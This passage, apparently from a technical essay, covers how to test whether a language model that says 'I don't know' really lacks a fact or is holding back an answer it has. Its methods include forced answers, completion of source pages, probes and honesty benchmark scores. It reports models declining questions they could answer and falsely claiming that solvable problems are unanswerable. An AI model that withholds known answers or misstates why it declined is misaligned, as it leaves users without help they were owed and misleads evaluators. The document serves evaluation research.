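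The answer options could explain part of this result. In one WikiProfile question, the model must pick the bassist who formed the band Love and Money with three former members of Friends Again. The right answer is Bobby Paterson, and the wrong options include James Grant and Stuart Kerr, two of those three former members. A model that has learned this can eliminate both without having learned anything about Paterson. In the reverse version, the model must pick the band the four of them formed, and one of the options is Friends Again, which the wording of the question rules out. If reverse questions often have weaker wrong options like this one, they would look easier for reasons unrelated to memory.

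If a question with four options is asked eight times, a model that picks at random has less than a 3% chance of getting at least five right. But a model with a hunch will pick the same option every time, so repetition doesn't distinguish a hunch from a stored fact. If the choices were Oasis, Blur, Pulp and Suede, knowing that the Boardwalk was in Manchester would be enough to get all eight right. The wrong options for that question should be other Manchester bands that started at about the same time.

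### Making the model answer

An evaluator can test for a withheld answer by removing the option to abstain. *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* uses the term *abstention inflation* for abstentions that occur only because the prompt allows them. The main experiments used three models and 1,000 logic problems, in which the models judged whether a conclusion was true or false. Adding "Unknown" as a third option lowered average accuracy by 19.8 percentage points, and the models chose it for 34.5% of the problems.

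The models chose "Cerulean" or "Triangular" almost as often when either word replaced "Unknown", so the word's meaning hardly mattered. One model's response described "Cerulean" as a placeholder for uncertainty. The abstentions also weren't random, since the models declined 66.1% of the affected problems in all three repeats.

The models then had to answer the problems they had declined and, as mentioned earlier, got about 66% right. This is less impressive than it sounds, because guessing gets half of all true-or-false questions right. If a model can solve a share *k* of the problems and guesses the rest, then

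*k* + (1 − *k*)/2 = 0.66

which gives *k* = 0.32. So the models had a withheld answer for roughly a third of the problems they declined, and were guessing at the other two-thirds.

The models' own explanations did not help identify that third. When asked whether they had abstained because they couldn't solve the problem or because nobody could, they answered that nobody could in 94.6–100% of cases, although every problem had an answer. An evaluator therefore shouldn't rely on a model's claim that a question is unanswerable.

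These results show that a model can withhold an answer it has, but the rates don't transfer to factual questions. The problems supply all the information needed, so they require logic but not recall. When the researchers added "Unknown" as a choice to four-option exam questions, including medical and general-knowledge ones, the models chose it for at most 7.4% of them. Larger models also withheld answers less often.

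Forcing the model to answer works best when a right guess is unlikely. The Oasis question is fairly good because there are many famous bands, but a question about the exact date of the gig would be better. A true-or-false question is close to useless for judging one case, since a model that doesn't know the answer will guess it half the time.

### How confidence drives abstention

A model that has an answer may withhold it because its confidence is low. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*. They turned 1,000 hard factual questions into multiple choice with four options and first required GPT-4o to pick one. It got 63.7% right. They measured its confidence as the probability it gave to its chosen option, adjusted to match how often choices with that probability were right. Then they asked the same questions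 again with a fifth option, to abstain.

GPT-4o abstained on 56.6% of the questions. Its confidence, measured beforehand, predicted these abstentions far better than the question's difficulty or topic, or how easily a search could find relevant text. GPT-4o was equally likely to answer or abstain at a confidence of about 77%. With that threshold, a model with 60% confidence in "Oasis" will usually abstain.

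GPT-4o's abstentions did little to separate the questions it could answer from those it couldn't. It got 69.1% of the attempted questions right, and it would have got about 60% of the declined ones right, assuming it would have given the same answers as before to the questions it still attempted. Its confidence separated the two kinds of question much better, with an AUC of 0.90. Part of the 60% comes from elimination, as with any multiple-choice test, because some wrong options were easy to dismiss. For a question about who won a scientific award, one option was "Golden Gate".

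The prompt probably added to the abstentions. It included a false warning that some questions might have no correct option, and the advice that it was better to be safe than sorry. But Llama 3.1 70B abstained on only 4% of the questions under the same instructions. Abstention rates depend heavily on the model and the wording, so an evaluator should record the exact instructions that produced an abstention.

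To test whether confidence causes abstention, Kumaran and colleagues changed the internal activity of Gemma 3 27B. They averaged its activity on questions where it strongly preferred an answer to abstaining, subtracted the average for questions where the preference was weak, and added or removed the difference while the model read new questions. The abstention rate ranged from 66.5%, when they lowered confidence, to 7.0%, when they raised it. Across that range, accuracy on attempted questions fell only from 59.2% to 53.7%, which implies that about half of the additional answers were right, compared with a quarter for random guessing.

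This is good evidence that a model can have a usable answer even when it abstains, but weaker evidence about the role of confidence. The researchers chose the two sets of questions by comparing the model's preference for its best answer with its preference for abstaining, so the difference they added may have partly pushed the model directly away from abstaining. They attribute 67.1% of the effect to a shift in confidence, but they measured that shift partly by how much probability the abstention option lost.

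### The parts of the model that decide

Nguyen and colleagues, whose margin between answering and abstaining was described at the start, looked for the parts of a model that set this margin. They gave each part an adjustable gate that could reduce its output to zero, and tuned the gates to make the model answer answerable questions and decline unanswerable ones. Then they pushed all the gates towards fully open, and separately towards fully closed. Most gates moved as pushed, and Nguyen and colleagues call the few parts whose gates did not the commit-abstain circuit. Parts whose gates stayed open when pushed closed favour answering, and parts whose gates stayed closed when pushed open favour abstaining.

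In all ten models, the parts that favour answering tended to come earlier than the parts that favour abstaining. The first two-thirds or so of the layers contained more than twice as many parts that favour answering. The model is therefore pushed towards answering first, and later parts have to overcome that push for it to say "I don't know".

Turning up the parts of the model that favour answering is another way to force an answer, and it has the same drawback. At moderate strength, it cut wrongful abstentions from 32% of answerable questions to 21%, but raised the share of unanswerable questions that the models answered from 30% to 42%. Using a small network to decide when to abstain, based on the activity of these parts, worked better. It cut wrongful abstentions to 12.7% and raised the overall share of correct decisions by 12.2 percentage points. The models evidently carry better information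 about whether a question is answerable than their replies show.

None of this shows whether the Oasis fact is in the weights. One of the three test sets covers questions with no definite answer, and the other two test whether a model detects that a supplied passage lacks the answer. The circuit might work similarly when a model can't recall a fact, but these experiments didn't test that.

### Looking for answers the model never gives

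With access to the weights, an evaluator can look for stored facts that no amount of questioning brings out. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, measure knowledge by how well a score ranks possible answers. For each question,

K = pairs in which the right answer scores higher ÷ all pairs of a right and a wrong answer

Suppose the candidates are Oasis and four other bands. If the model's probabilities rank Oasis above two of the four, K is 0.5. If a score based on its hidden states ranks Oasis above all four, K is 1. Gekhman and colleagues call the difference hidden knowledge when the internal score does better than every score based on output probabilities.

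The internal score comes from a probe, a simple classifier trained to predict from the model's hidden states whether an answer is right. The study tested three open models with seven to nine billion parameters on about 1,700 questions about spouses, authors, manufacturers and record labels, whose answers are hard to guess. Each model answered every question 1,000 times to supply candidate answers for scoring. On average, measured knowledge was 40% higher with the probe than with the best method based on output probabilities, though the gap ranged from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma.

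For 56% of the questions, none of the model's 1,000 answers was right. Gekhman and colleagues then added the right answer to the candidates by hand. In 9% of all questions, the probe ranked it above every wrong answer even though the model had never produced it.

The probe could have ranked those answers first even if the models hadn't stored them, although Gekhman and colleagues conclude that the models knew them perfectly. They trained the probe on about 2,000 other questions of the same four kinds, so it may have learned what right answers to such questions tend to look like. The name of a real and fairly well-known record label could score higher than a name the model made up, even if the model hadn't stored who signed to it. The right answer is also more likely to rank first by luck when there are few different wrong answers. It is very unlikely to beat hundreds of names that way, but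 it has a one-in-six chance if the model keeps repeating the same five wrong names. Running the probe on facts from after the model's training data would show how often it ranks the right answer first when the model can't have stored it.

Choosing the answer the probe ranked highest out of the 1,000 a model had produced improved accuracy by 12% in relative terms over taking the model's single most likely answer. Calderon and colleagues suggest that some of this hidden knowledge would come out in the right context, such as the opening of the source page. Supplying such context is worth trying first because it needs no access to the weights and no labelled questions.

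If a probe can find "Oasis" but the model never gives that answer in 1,000 attempts, the fact may count as stored under the encoding standard. Abstaining is still correct under the recall standard, because a user who asks about the Boardwalk can't get the answer from the model.

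## Reaching a verdict on a single abstention

The results of these tests have to add up to a judgement about one reply. Suppose somebody asks a model who the support act was at a minor Manchester gig in 1991. A fan site lists the line-up, but the model replies that it doesn't know. There are four possible verdicts:

- Not stored: the fact isn't in the weights, whether or not it was in the training corpus.
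- Stored but not recalled: the fact is in the weights, but an ordinary question doesn't bring it out.
- Withheld: the model gives the right answer when it has to answer.
- Undetermined: none of the other three is likely enough.

The evaluator should decide what "likely enough" means before testing. The example below uses 75%, but anyone planning to accuse a developer of making its model evasive should use a higher threshold.

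### The order of work

The first step is to check that the reply is an abstention. Empty replies, technical failures and replies from the wrong model don't count, and Şenol and colleagues exclude all of them. Abstentions can also be hard to spot. In *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, Moon (2026) asked 12 versions of four small open models short factual questions. Under the basic instructions, the models declined in the first sentence of 12.7% of replies and declined less directly in another 7.7%, so a search of first sentences for "I don't know" would miss over a third of the abstentions.

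The prompt may also have caused the abstention. When Moon added a line telling the models to reply with only an answer or "I abstain", the average abstention rate rose from 20% to 91%. Prompt wording can also reduce abstention. Moon trained one model to abstain when its chance of being right was below a stated threshold, and at a threshold of 75% it answered about 1% of questions. Adding "Keep your reply to a few words" before the question raised that to 93–94%. So the evaluator should first ask the question again in a plain prompt that doesn't mention abstaining.

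The rest of the order depends on access.

| What the evaluator has | Order of work |
|---|---|
| Text only | Dates and invented names; plain prompt; forced answers; completion of a source page; about ten rewordings; search of a stand-in corpus |
| Token probabilities too | The same, but after the plain prompt, check whether the right answer is among the alternatives the interface lists |
| Open weights | Dates and names; plain prompt; probability of the right answer after the question and after the source passage; forced answers and completion; hidden states; membership inference last |
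| Open corpus and weights | Dates and names; search of the corpus; then as for open weights if the fact is there |

Cheap tests that can settle the case come first. Questioning the model costs little. Calderon and colleagues put the price of testing a leading model on all 2,150 WikiProfile facts at about $500, or 23 cents a fact. Membership inference comes last because it misses most pages the model trained on.

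A model's hidden states can help identify an answer it withheld. *No Answer Needed* (2025) describes a direction in them that predicts, from the question alone, whether the model will answer correctly. Questions the models declined scored even lower on this direction than questions they got wrong. If a declined question scores as high as those the model usually gets right, the model may have withheld an answer it knew. A low score is less useful because the model may never have learned the fact, or may have learned it but be unable to recall it.

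Some results settle the verdict immediately. If the band is invented, the model can't have stored the fact. If the model names the right support act nine times out of ten when it has to answer, it withheld the answer, because guessing wouldn't produce an obscure band's name that often. Otherwise, the evaluator can stop when no remaining test could change the verdict. About ten rewordings are usually enough, though Kim and colleagues recommend checking this for the questions at hand by plotting how the results change as rewordings are added.

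The completion test has become harder to run on the newest closed models because it requires extended reasoning to be off. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide*, thinking is always on in these models, and prompting Fable 5.2 to answer directly doesn't stop it at medium effort or above. They also reject requests that supply the start of the model's reply, so the source passage has to go in the user's message. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page lists reasoning settings from "low" to "max", with no option to turn reasoning off. Some other models still have that option. OpenAI offers a "none" setting for GPT-6.1 Terra but not for GPT-6.1 Sol. Since October 2026, Anthropic's interface has reported which of its models let users disable thinking, according to Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026).

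### A worked case

The figures in this example are illustrative. The evaluator starts with a prior probability for each explanation, based on similar questions that the same model has declined. The priors therefore already account for the abstention, so counting it again would be a mistake.

The evaluator then makes the model answer the question ten times, and every answer is wrong. This would be surprising if the model had withheld the right answer, but not if it had never stored that answer. Next, the evaluator gives the model the fan site's page, cut off just before the name of the support act, and the model supplies the right name.

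| | Not stored | Stored but not recalled | Withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Chance that all forced answers are wrong | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.05 |
| Chance that completion succeeds | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| Product of the three | 0.0238 | 0.2160 | 0.0095 |
| Share of the total | 10% | 87% | 4% |

Each share in the last row is that column's product divided by the sum of all three products (about 0.249). The shares add up to 101% because of rounding.

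Based on the forced answers alone, "not stored" would have been at 66% and "stored but not recalled" at 33%, so an evaluator who stopped there would have leaned towards the wrong conclusion. The completion test reverses the order because a model that had never stored the name would rarely produce it.

Would searching a stand-in corpus help? Suppose the chance of a hit is 0.6 if the fact isn't stored and 0.8 if it is. The two are close because many facts that a model fails to store were in its corpus anyway. A hit changes the result only to about 7%, 89% and 4%. A miss would change it to 17%, 79% and 3%. "Stored but not recalled" stays above 75% either way, so the evaluator could have skipped the search. (If the fan page came from the stand-in corpus in the first place, the evaluator already has the hit and should count it once.)

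The verdict is much more sensitive to the chance of a successful completion without storage, which is higher if the model reasons before answering. If that chance were 0.20 instead of 0.05, the result would be 30%, 67% and 3%, and the verdict would be "undetermined". An evaluator of Fable 5.2 or GPT-6 Astra should expect to reach that verdict more often.

### If the completion test fails

Now suppose the model can't complete the page either. The chance of this failure is 0.95 if the fact isn't stored, 0.10 if it is stored but not recalled, and 0.05 if the answer was withheld. With the same priors and the same ten wrong answers, the probability is about 95% for "not stored", 5% for "stored but not recalled", and almost zero for "withheld".

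"I don't know" is then the right reply for the model as it is, even if the fact was in the training corpus. A hit in the stand-in corpus only lowers the probability that the fact isn't stored to 93%. Proof that the developer trained on the fan page would show that training failed to teach the fact, which may be a fair complaint about the model's size or its data, but not about its reply. Training this model to abstain less would just make it name some other band.

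### Where the priors come from

A prior of 0.5 for "not stored" suits an obscure fact, but it would be far too high if a leading model were asked the Oasis question. The next table combines the same test results with three sets of priors. Each cell gives the percentages for not stored, stored but not recalled, and withheld, in that order.

| Case | Priors | Completion succeeds | Completion fails |
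|---|---|---|---|
| Minor gig, large model | 50 / 30 / 20 | 10 / 87 / 4 | 95 / 5 / 0 |
| Oasis, leading model | 10 / 60 / 30 | 1 / 96 / 3 | 65 / 35 / 1 |
| Minor gig, very small model | 90 / 7 / 3 | 45 / 53 / 2 | 99 / 1 / 0 |

Two of the six results are below 75%, and in both the test contradicts a strong prior. If a leading model can't complete a page about Oasis, the evaluator should try another page before concluding that the model never stored one of the best-known facts about the band. If a very small model completes the fan page, luck is still a serious possibility.

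The encoding rates that Calderon and colleagues measured are a rough starting point for facts from Wikipedia. But those rates cover all the facts tested, and the evaluator needs the rate among questions the model declined, which depends on how readily it declines.

Models differ greatly in how often they abstain. In *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026), a multiple-choice benchmark on Arctic science, ChatGPT Astra abstained on 63% of the questions that had a right answer among the options. Its overall abstention rate of about 69% implies a rate of roughly 74% on the questions with no right option, if the two kinds were equally common. An abstention from this model was therefore almost no evidence of whether a question had a right option. ChatGPT 5.6 Sol abstained on only about 1% of all questions, so priors based on one of these models would not work for the other.

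The best source for the prior is a small pilot with the same model and prompt. The evaluator collects questions of the same kind that the model has declined, makes it answer them, and counts how many it gets right. Moon's results allow this calculation for the released version of OLMo 3 7B. With the "I abstain" line in the prompt and a stated threshold of 50%, the model declined 483 of 500 questions. When told never to abstain, it answered 32% of those questions correctly. Some of those answers were lucky guesses, but a prior of 0.2 for "withheld" would probably be too low for that model and prompt.

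An error in the prior for "withheld" has little effect once the forced answers are all wrong. In the worked case, doubling that prior to 0.4 and shrinking the other two in proportion raises the posterior probability of "withheld" from 4% to about 10%.

### Counting the same evidence twice

Multiplying the chances together assumes that, if a given explanation is true, one test result doesn't make another more likely. This assumption is often false, and relying on it then usually makes the verdict look more certain than it is.

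Suppose the evaluator repeats the completion test with the same fan page but ends the passage with a direct question, and the model gets it right again. If the evaluator treats this second success as independent evidence, the probability that the fact is not stored falls from 10% to 0.6%. But if something on the page revealed the answer the first time, it probably did so again. If a model without the fact has a 60% chance of succeeding again, and a model with the fact has a 95% chance, the probability falls only to 6%, about ten times the estimate that assumes independence.

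Failures can also be linked. Ten wrong forced answers suggest that the fact is stored weakly, if at all, and a weakly stored fact is also harder to complete from its source page. If this raises the chance of a failed completion from 0.10 to 0.20 for a stored but unrecalled fact, the probability of "not stored" in the second case is 90% instead of 95%. That wouldn't change the verdict at a 75% threshold, but it would at a threshold between 90% and 95%.

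This is why the worked case treats the ten forced answers as a single result. Rewordings of one question should also count as one result, as should prompts based on the same page. A second page by a different writer gives more evidence than five more prompts based on the first page.

### Checking the procedure on an open model

The chances in the worked case are invented, and a real evaluation should measure them. Evaluators can partly do this for an open model with a searchable corpus, using the search method that Gu and colleagues developed for NanoKnow. Their index of nanochat's training corpus is only 326 gigabytes.

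1. Collect several hundred facts of the kind in question and search the corpus for each, reading the hits.
2. Put the questions to the model and keep the ones it declines.
3. Run the forced-answer and completion tests on those.
4. Count how often each combination of results occurs for facts that are in the corpus and for facts that aren't. Counting combinations, instead of multiplying separate rates, takes care of the links between tests.
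5. Repeat the procedure on facts held back from the first four steps. Verdicts given a probability of about 85% should be right about 85% of the time.

The "not stored" column comes from facts missing from the corpus, apart from the few that the search overlooked. The sample has to be fairly large, because with 100 such facts and a true rate of lucky completions of 5%, the margin of error is about four percentage points either way. That error alone could put "not stored" anywhere from 2% to 16% in the worked case. Using about 450 facts would halve the margin.

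The other two columns are harder to fill, because finding a fact in the corpus doesn't show that the model stored it. One solution is to train the model further on invented facts until it reliably completes the passages, then see which facts it fails to recall when asked plain questions. But these newly learned facts may be easier to recall than a fact that appeared once among trillions of training tokens. This method also counts a fact as stored only if the model can complete the passage, so it can't measure how often the completion test misses a stored fact. Testing completion on a second passage, worded differently and kept out of the training, would give a fairer estimate.

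Even well-measured rates may not apply to a larger closed model. Small models can fail these tests because they are bad at answering questions. A nanochat model with 1.9 billion weights gave the exact answer to only 47% of the supported Natural Questions items, even with a passage containing the answer in the prompt. If a model that had stored the name failed the completion test half the time, the probability that the name was not stored would be 78% after a failed completion, instead of 95%. A leading model would fail less often for that reason, but it would also guess better from the clues on a page, which would raise the rate of lucky completions.

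Rates can fail to carry over from one set of questions to another, even within a single model. Moon asked each of the 12 versions to judge its own answers, used questions with known answers to convert those judgements into probabilities, and kept only the answers with a probability above 75%. When Moon derived the conversion from TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, and applied it to PopQA, which deliberately includes obscure subjects, fewer than 75% of the kept answers were right. The reverse transfer was too cautious. A procedure validated on well-known facts is therefore likely to be overconfident about minor gigs.

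For a closed model, the evaluator can measure the "not stored" column directly by testing the model on pages about minor gigs announced after its release. If the model completes 20% of these pages correctly, that figure should replace the 0.05 in the worked case. The "stored but not recalled" column has no equivalent check, because the completion test is itself the main way to find such facts in a closed model.

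## What honesty and calibration scores can claim

Few evaluators examine abstentions individually. Benchmark makers ask a model thousands of questions, count its right answers, wrong answers and abstentions, and publish a few scores. Developers and reviewers then cite the scores as evidence that a model is honest or knows its own limits.

Honesty and calibration scores can support some claims without access to the training corpus. If a model gives wrong answers to 15% of the questions on a test, that is true whatever its developer trained it on. Evaluators can also measure whether its stated confidence matches how often it is right, and whether it contradicts under pressure what it said when asked plainly. Claims about why a model abstained are harder to support. An evaluator can show that the model withheld an answer only by getting it to give that answer. Showing that it declined because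 it had never seen the fact requires evidence about the corpus, which scores calculated from ordinary replies don't provide.

### Scores built from three counts

Suppose a model answers 600 of 1,000 questions correctly, answers 150 wrongly and declines the other 250.

| Score | Formula | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | right ÷ all questions | 60% |
| Net score | 100 × (right − wrong) ÷ all questions | 45 |
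| Hallucination rate | wrong ÷ all questions not answered correctly | 37.5% |
| Coverage | answered ÷ all questions | 75% |
| Risk at that coverage | wrong ÷ answered | 20% |

The first three come from AA-Omniscience, a closed-book benchmark run by Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes the original version, which had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software. An automated system wrote the questions from authoritative sources, and each required a short, exact answer. The system also tested the questions on leading models to make sure the final set was hard enough, so a model's accuracy does not estimate how much it knows about law or health in general.

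The model is instructed to answer only if it is confident, because abstaining is better than being wrong. A second model grades each reply as right, partly right, wrong or not attempted. For a question about the heating value of coal coke to one decimal place, the right answer is 24.8, and "25" is partly right. Partly right answers don't change the net score, but they count among the questions not answered correctly, which lowers the hallucination rate a little. The earlier example leaves out partly right answers.

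The hallucination rate is calculated only over the questions a model did not get right, though it is easy to misread as the share of all its answers that are wrong. In the example, 20% of the answers are wrong, and the hallucination rate is almost twice that. Artificial Analysis describes the rate as how often a model answers wrongly when it should have admitted ignorance. This assumes the model was ignorant each time. Some of the 150 wrong answers may be about facts the model had stored but failed to recall, and it may have had good reason to be confident in a few of them.

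A model that declines every question gets a net score of 0, the same as one that gets half right and half wrong. Jackson and colleagues point out that a model that always abstained would have ranked fourth among the 36 they first tested. No real model came close to always abstaining, though one attempted only 42% of the questions.

### Calibration error and risk

None of the first three scores uses the model's confidence. Expected calibration error does. The evaluator asks for a confidence with each answer, sorts the answers into bins of similar confidence, and compares the average confidence in each bin with the share of answers that are right:

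ECE = Σ (n_b ÷ N) × |share right in bin b − average confidence in bin b|

Here n_b is the number of answers in the bin and N is the total number of answers. Suppose the example model gave 500 of its 750 answers with an average confidence of 95% and got 450 of them right, which is 90%. It gave the other 250 with an average confidence of 70% and got 150 right, which is 60%. The model is somewhat overconfident, since its confidence exceeds its accuracy by 5 points in the first bin and 10 in the second. Weighting these gaps by the size of each bin gives an error of about 6.7 points.

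A model can have a low calibration error even if its confidence doesn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones. If the same model had reported 80% confidence in all 750 answers, its calibration error would be zero, because 600 of the 750, exactly 80%, were right. But its confidence would be useless for deciding which answers to trust. A report of calibration error therefore also needs a measure of whether right answers get higher confidence than wrong ones, such as the AUC.

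Another score is risk at a given coverage. The evaluator ranks the answers by confidence, keeps only the most confident ones, and calculates what share of those are wrong. If the example model gave only its 500 most confident answers, its coverage would be 50% and its risk 10%, compared with 20% at its actual coverage of 75%. A model that declines more questions usually has a lower risk simply because it has dropped its least confident answers, so the evaluator should compare two models at the same coverage to be fair.

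These measures leave out abstentions, so a model can be perfectly calibrated on the questions it answers and still decline hundreds that it would have answered correctly. They can include abstentions only if the model also reports its confidence in the answer it would have given. A confidence figure attached to "I don't know" is not enough, since EHQ-3000 showed that models use it to mean different things.

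### Where leading models stand

Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the current version, ranks Claude Fable 5.2 first for both net score (67) and accuracy (79%) at its highest effort setting. Subtracting the net score from the accuracy gives the share of questions it got wrong, about 12%. Dividing that by the 21% it failed to answer correctly gives a hallucination rate of about 57%. Because the published figures are rounded, the true rate could be anywhere from 51% to 63%.

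The lowest hallucination rate is 4%, which Gemini 4 Carbon achieved at medium effort and Gemini 4 Argon at high effort. Part of the difference between that and Fable's 57% comes from how often each model declined to answer. Versions of Fable 5.2 hold the three highest net scores on the list, and the third is 64, so Carbon's net score is at most 64. With a hallucination rate of 4%, its accuracy is at most about 66%. Carbon must therefore have declined, or only partly answered, at least a third of the questions.

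Carbon may have lacked those facts and reported this accurately, or it might have got many of them right if forced to answer. Its scores are compatible with both explanations.

A low hallucination rate doesn't require much knowledge either. LFM3-1.7B has the third-lowest rate, at 8%, but its name indicates 1.7 billion weights, few enough that it probably stores little of what the benchmark covers. By contrast, *Behold Mythos!* reported that the earlier Claude Fable 5 led on both net score and accuracy but came only 15th for avoiding hallucinations. Whether that makes it a good choice depends on how much harm a wrong answer does.

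Fable 5.2's result is also labeled "Default Fallback". Anthropic's safeguards can pass some requests to a less capable model, so a few of the replies may not be Fable's own. This hardly matters to someone choosing a service, but it would matter to anyone studying what Fable 5.2 has stored.

Artificial Analysis publishes some of its questions and keeps the rest private, which makes it possible to check for training on the published ones without access to training data. If developers had commonly trained on the published questions and answers, their models should score higher on those than on the private ones. Across 86 models, the average score was 0.2 points lower on the public questions, and the two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.991. These results show no sign of a widespread advantage, though the average could hide one or two models that had one. The check covers only training on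 the benchmark's own questions, not training on the documents that state the facts.

### What a net score hides

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, published on 1 September, contains a good real example. The two have identical weights, and Anthropic ran its factual tests on Mythos 5.1, which has looser safeguards. On the public AA-Omniscience questions, Mythos 5.1 had a net score of 0.57, or 57 on the scale used above. That was slightly below its predecessor Mythos 5, with a difference within the margin of error, and ahead of all the other Claude models. (Fable 5.2's score of 67 isn't comparable, because Artificial Analysis launched v1.1 in October and dropped questions that had become too easy.)

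Mythos 5.1 and Mythos 5 had nearly the same net score, but Mythos 5.1 abstained less often and gave both more right answers and more wrong ones. A model could get a net score of 57 by answering 57% of the questions correctly and declining the rest, or by answering all of them and getting 78.5% right and 21.5% wrong.

The net scores are nearly tied, so Mythos 5.1's increase in right answers over Mythos 5 must have been about as large as its increase in wrong ones. If it otherwise answered much as Mythos 5 did, it was right about half the time on the questions that only it attempted. Blind guesses at exact names, dates and numbers would be right far less often.

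One explanation is that Mythos 5 was withholding answers. Another is that Mythos 5.1 had learned or could recall more facts, in which case Mythos 5 was right to decline. Making Mythos 5 answer the questions it had declined would help distinguish between these explanations, and it wouldn't require Anthropic's training data.

### Accounting for 250 abstentions

The example model declined 250 questions. Its scores would be the same whether it could have answered all of them correctly or none, so anywhere from 0 to 250 of the abstentions could have been needless.

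Forced answers narrow the range. Suppose the evaluator makes the model answer the 250 questions and it gets 90 right. Some of those will be luck. If blind guesses succeed 10% of the time and W is the number of withheld answers, then

W + 0.10 × (250 − W) = 90

which gives a W of about 72. The other 18 or so right answers were lucky guesses. Chance variation in the number of lucky guesses adds a margin of error of about nine either way.

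The assumed rate of lucky guesses makes a larger difference. At 5%, the estimate rises to 82 withheld answers, and at 20% it falls to 50. If guesses succeeded 36% of the time, they would account for all 90 right answers, leaving no evidence of withholding. The evaluator should measure the rate instead of assuming it, for example by asking about events after the model's release.

The calculation estimates how many answers the model withheld but doesn't identify them. The 72 are among the 90 correct answers the model gave when it had to answer. The evaluator would need to repeat those 90 questions to see which answers are stable.

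That leaves about 178 abstentions where the model had no answer to give. It may have stored some of these facts and failed to recall them, and the forced answers don't count those cases. To count them, the evaluator needs the completion test, with source pages for the 178 questions. The 150 wrong answers could include recall failures too, so adding 178 and 150 could overstate the number of facts the model lacks. Even a perfect count of stored facts wouldn't show how many of the missing ones were in the corpus.

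Now suppose that the developer fixes the problem and the next version gives those 72 answers.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 600 | 672 |
| Wrong | 150 | 150 |
| Declined | 250 | 178 |
| Net score | 45 | 52.2 |
| Hallucination rate | 37.5% | 45.7% |

The new version makes the same mistakes as the old one and gives 72 more right answers, yet its hallucination rate is eight points higher. This is because the rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions not answered correctly, and the second number has fallen. The same effect probably explains part of Fable 5.2's high rate, since its 79% accuracy leaves a small denominator. An evaluator who wants to know how often a model misleads people should also look at wrong answers as a share of all questions and of all answers given.

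### Scoring against a stated threshold

Most benchmarks give no points for either a wrong answer or an abstention, so a model can only gain by guessing. Kalai and colleagues propose stating in the instructions a confidence threshold, *t*, that the model should meet before it answers. A right answer then earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points.

That penalty makes the threshold the break-even point. A model whose chance of being right is *p* can expect to earn

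p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

by answering. This is above zero when p is greater than t and below zero when p is less than t. With a threshold of 75% the penalty is 3 points. A model that is 80% sure can expect to gain 0.2 points by answering, and one that is 60% sure can expect to lose 0.6.

The next table shows total points for three ways of answering the same 1,000 questions. The model can give only its 500 surest answers (450 right), give its usual 750 answers (600 right), or answer all 1,000 questions (690 right, 90 of them forced).

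| Threshold | Penalty for a wrong answer | 500 surest answers | Usual 750 answers | All 1,000 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 450 | 600 | 690 |
| 50% | 1 | 400 | 450 | 380 |
| 75% | 3 | 300 | 150 | −240 |
| 90% | 9 | 0 | −750 | −2,100 |

The best amount of caution depends on the penalty for wrong answers. With no penalty, the model should answer everything. At a 50% threshold, its usual behaviour is the best of the three. At 75%, it should also decline the 250 answers it was less sure of, because only 60% of those were right. At 90%, it can at best break even.

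AA-Omniscience fits this scheme with a threshold of 50%, because a wrong answer loses as many points as a right one gains. But its instructions only call for the model to be confident, without stating the threshold. A model that takes "confident" to mean 90% sure will decline many questions it had a good chance of getting right, and this cautious reading of the instructions will lower its net score. Stating the threshold, as Kalai and colleagues propose, removes that ambiguity.

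Under their rule, whether a model should abstain depends on its chance of being right, not on whether it saw the fact in training. At a threshold of 50%, a model that never saw a fact should still answer if it can work the fact out from related ones with an 80% chance of being right. This seems the right standard for anyone deciding whether to rely on a model.

The evaluator can't observe the model's chance of being right on a single question, so the score supports claims about its decisions on average but doesn't show whether a particular abstention was correct. Declining the 250 questions as a group was correct at a threshold of 50%, since the model got only 36% of them right when it had to answer. But the group probably included about 72 questions it should have answered, and answering only those would have raised the total from 450 to 522.

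Models also don't reliably follow the threshold they are given, as Moon's experiments with prompt wording showed. Running the same questions at several thresholds would reveal this. As the threshold rises, a model that follows the instruction should answer fewer questions and get a larger share of its answers right.

### When "unknown" means "failed when sampled"

To score abstentions directly, a benchmark needs a list of questions the model should decline. The list in EHQ-3000 is based on dates, invented names, missing values and obscurity. For their honesty training, Yang and colleagues instead asked the model each question several times and labeled the ones it failed as "unknown".

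Song, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Delineating Knowledge Boundaries for Honest Large Vision-Language Models*, identified which facts were unknown to models that answer questions about pictures. They first removed poor images and unclear questions. Then they sampled ten answers to each remaining question and labelled the fact "unknown" if fewer than seven were right. They argue that, after this filtering, failures can reliably be attributed to gaps in the model's knowledge.

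The filtering rules out some other causes, but not retrieval failure. A model that correctly answers a hard-to-guess question 60% of the time has almost certainly stored the fact, yet with ten samples and a pass mark of seven, the fact has a 62% chance of being labelled "unknown". Even a fact that the model gets right 80% of the time has a 12% chance. When the question includes a picture, a model may also know when an opera house opened but fail to recognise the building in the photograph. The evaluator could check for this by asking about the opera house by name.

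Song and colleagues used the labels to train models to refuse "unknown" questions, then scored them with a "truthful rate", the share of all questions that were either answered correctly or labelled "unknown" and refused. One kind of fine-tuning raised the truthful rate of LLaVA-1.5 7B from 47.6% to 67.1%. Its correct answers fell from 45.8% to 34.4% of all questions, while refusals of "unknown" questions rose from 1.8% to 32.7%. Another method, tested with examples in the prompt, reached a similar truthful rate, and correct answers fell by only 2.7 points. If the model had stored some of the facts it now refuses to give, those refusals would still count as admissions of ignorance in the truthful rate.

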